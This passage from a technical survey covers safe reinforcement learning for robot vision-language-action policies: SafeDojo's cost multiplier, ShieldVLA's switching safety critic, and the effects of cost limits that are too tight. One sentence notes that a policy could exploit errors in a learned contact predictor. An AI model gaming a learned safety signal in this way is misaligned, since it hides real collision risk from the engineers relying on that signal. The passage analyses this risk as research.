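*SafeDojo* (June 2026) applies this form to a VLA model without risking collisions in training. A video model predicts what the cameras would see if the robot carried out its planned actions. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. For each starting scene, the program imagines 16 rollouts and measures how far each one's reward and cost lie from the group average, in standard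 deviations. It then subtracts $\eta$ times the cost figure from the reward figure. The multiplier follows

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost and 0.2 is the limit.

On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, safe success rose from 39.0% for the starting policy to 53.3%. SafeVLA, an earlier method that also uses a cost limit, reached 45.0%. When obstacles were in positions that the training had not covered, the two methods performed about equally, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

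In tests on one of the tasks, removing the task reward cut the success rate from 60% to 3%, since a policy that only has to avoid contact can simply do nothing. Safe success on this task also depended on the starting value of the multiplier $\eta$. It was 38% when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

An automatic weight should not depend so much on its starting value, but training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. At the selected checkpoint, the average cost was 0.101, well below the limit. At that cost, each update lowers $\eta$ by about 0.005, so 20 updates would bring it from 0.6 to only 0.5. Measuring costs relative to the group may add to the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences between 16 safe rollouts.

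The cost of 0.101 is also a network's prediction about imagined video. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that a predicted cost within the limit does not show that the robot will meet the limit in use. A policy could learn to exploit errors in the contact predictor, as policies do with other learned rewards.

### Penalties only where danger is near

Tayal and Nambi's *ShieldVLA* (September 2026) objects that a multiplier applies the same penalty weight everywhere, so the policy has to trade task reward against safety even in open space, which can make it too cautious. It also objects that a limit on average cost still permits occasional serious violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this limitation in its own guarantee, which covers expected cost and not every rollout. An arm limited to an average of 0.05 collisions per attempt may still hit something once in every 20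 attempts.

Their method, ShieldVLA, trains a safety critic to estimate the worst moment still to come. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. The critic learns to approximate

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

which is the lowest discounted margin on the safest available course. Because it takes a minimum and not a sum, many safe steps cannot make up for one collision. Where the critic judges the policy's next action safe, the policy trains on task reward with no safety penalty at all. Elsewhere it ignores the task and trains only to raise the critic's estimate. For the pillar task, an arm 20 cm from the pillar would simply head for the goal, and an arm about to hit the pillar would learn to turn away.

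In a simulated reaching task with a Franka arm and one obstacle, ShieldVLA reached the target without a violation in 45% of attempts, compared with 34% for SafeVLA and 10% for a model trained without safety measures. Its average safety cost was 3.5, compared with 13.4 and 45.0. To test whether switching between objectives caused the improvement, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a penalty in every state. With this change, safe success on a navigation task with a wheeled robot fell from 54% to 33%, and the average safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

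The switch can also cause inaction if the critic predicts danger everywhere. ShieldVLA gets its margins from a vision-language model that rates camera images for hazards such as closeness to obstacles. When Tayal and Nambi replaced these ratings with a simple collision signal, safe success on the Franka task fell to 25%, although the safety cost also fell, to 1.2. They explain that the signal did not indicate how close a collision was, so the critic blocked the task too early. However, the collision-signal version succeeded more often than the standard version at fetching objects, one of the four tasks tested.

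### Limits that are too tight

A cost limit keeps the task as the objective only if the robot can do the task within the limit. Suppose the cost in the pillar task is the clearance shortfall, so that going to the goal has a cost of 0.4 and retreating has a cost of zero. If these are the only two options and the limit is 0.1, the best permitted policy goes to the goal in a quarter of attempts and retreats in the rest. The multiplier then settles at 25, the weight at which a fixed penalty cancelled the bonus of 10. With a limit of zero, the best permitted policy always retreats. Better training would not help in either case, because the optimal policy includes retreating.

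*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for four methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 20 on every task. The limit left all four methods with returns near zero on pushing an object and pressing buttons, but three of them still earned more than 23 points on reaching a goal.

Loosening the limit is not always a good remedy. *SB-TRPO* (2025) raised it from zero to 15 for several existing methods. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

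A designer can also set both a minimum success rate and a maximum cost. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and writes a robot's entire objective as constraints, with multipliers in place of hand-chosen weights. In the pillar example, requiring 95% success at a maximum average cost of 0.1 would rule out retreating, but neither option, nor any mixture of the two, would meet both requirements. Both multipliers would keep rising, and the engineer could at least see from this that the arm needs a safer route or the limit needs to change.
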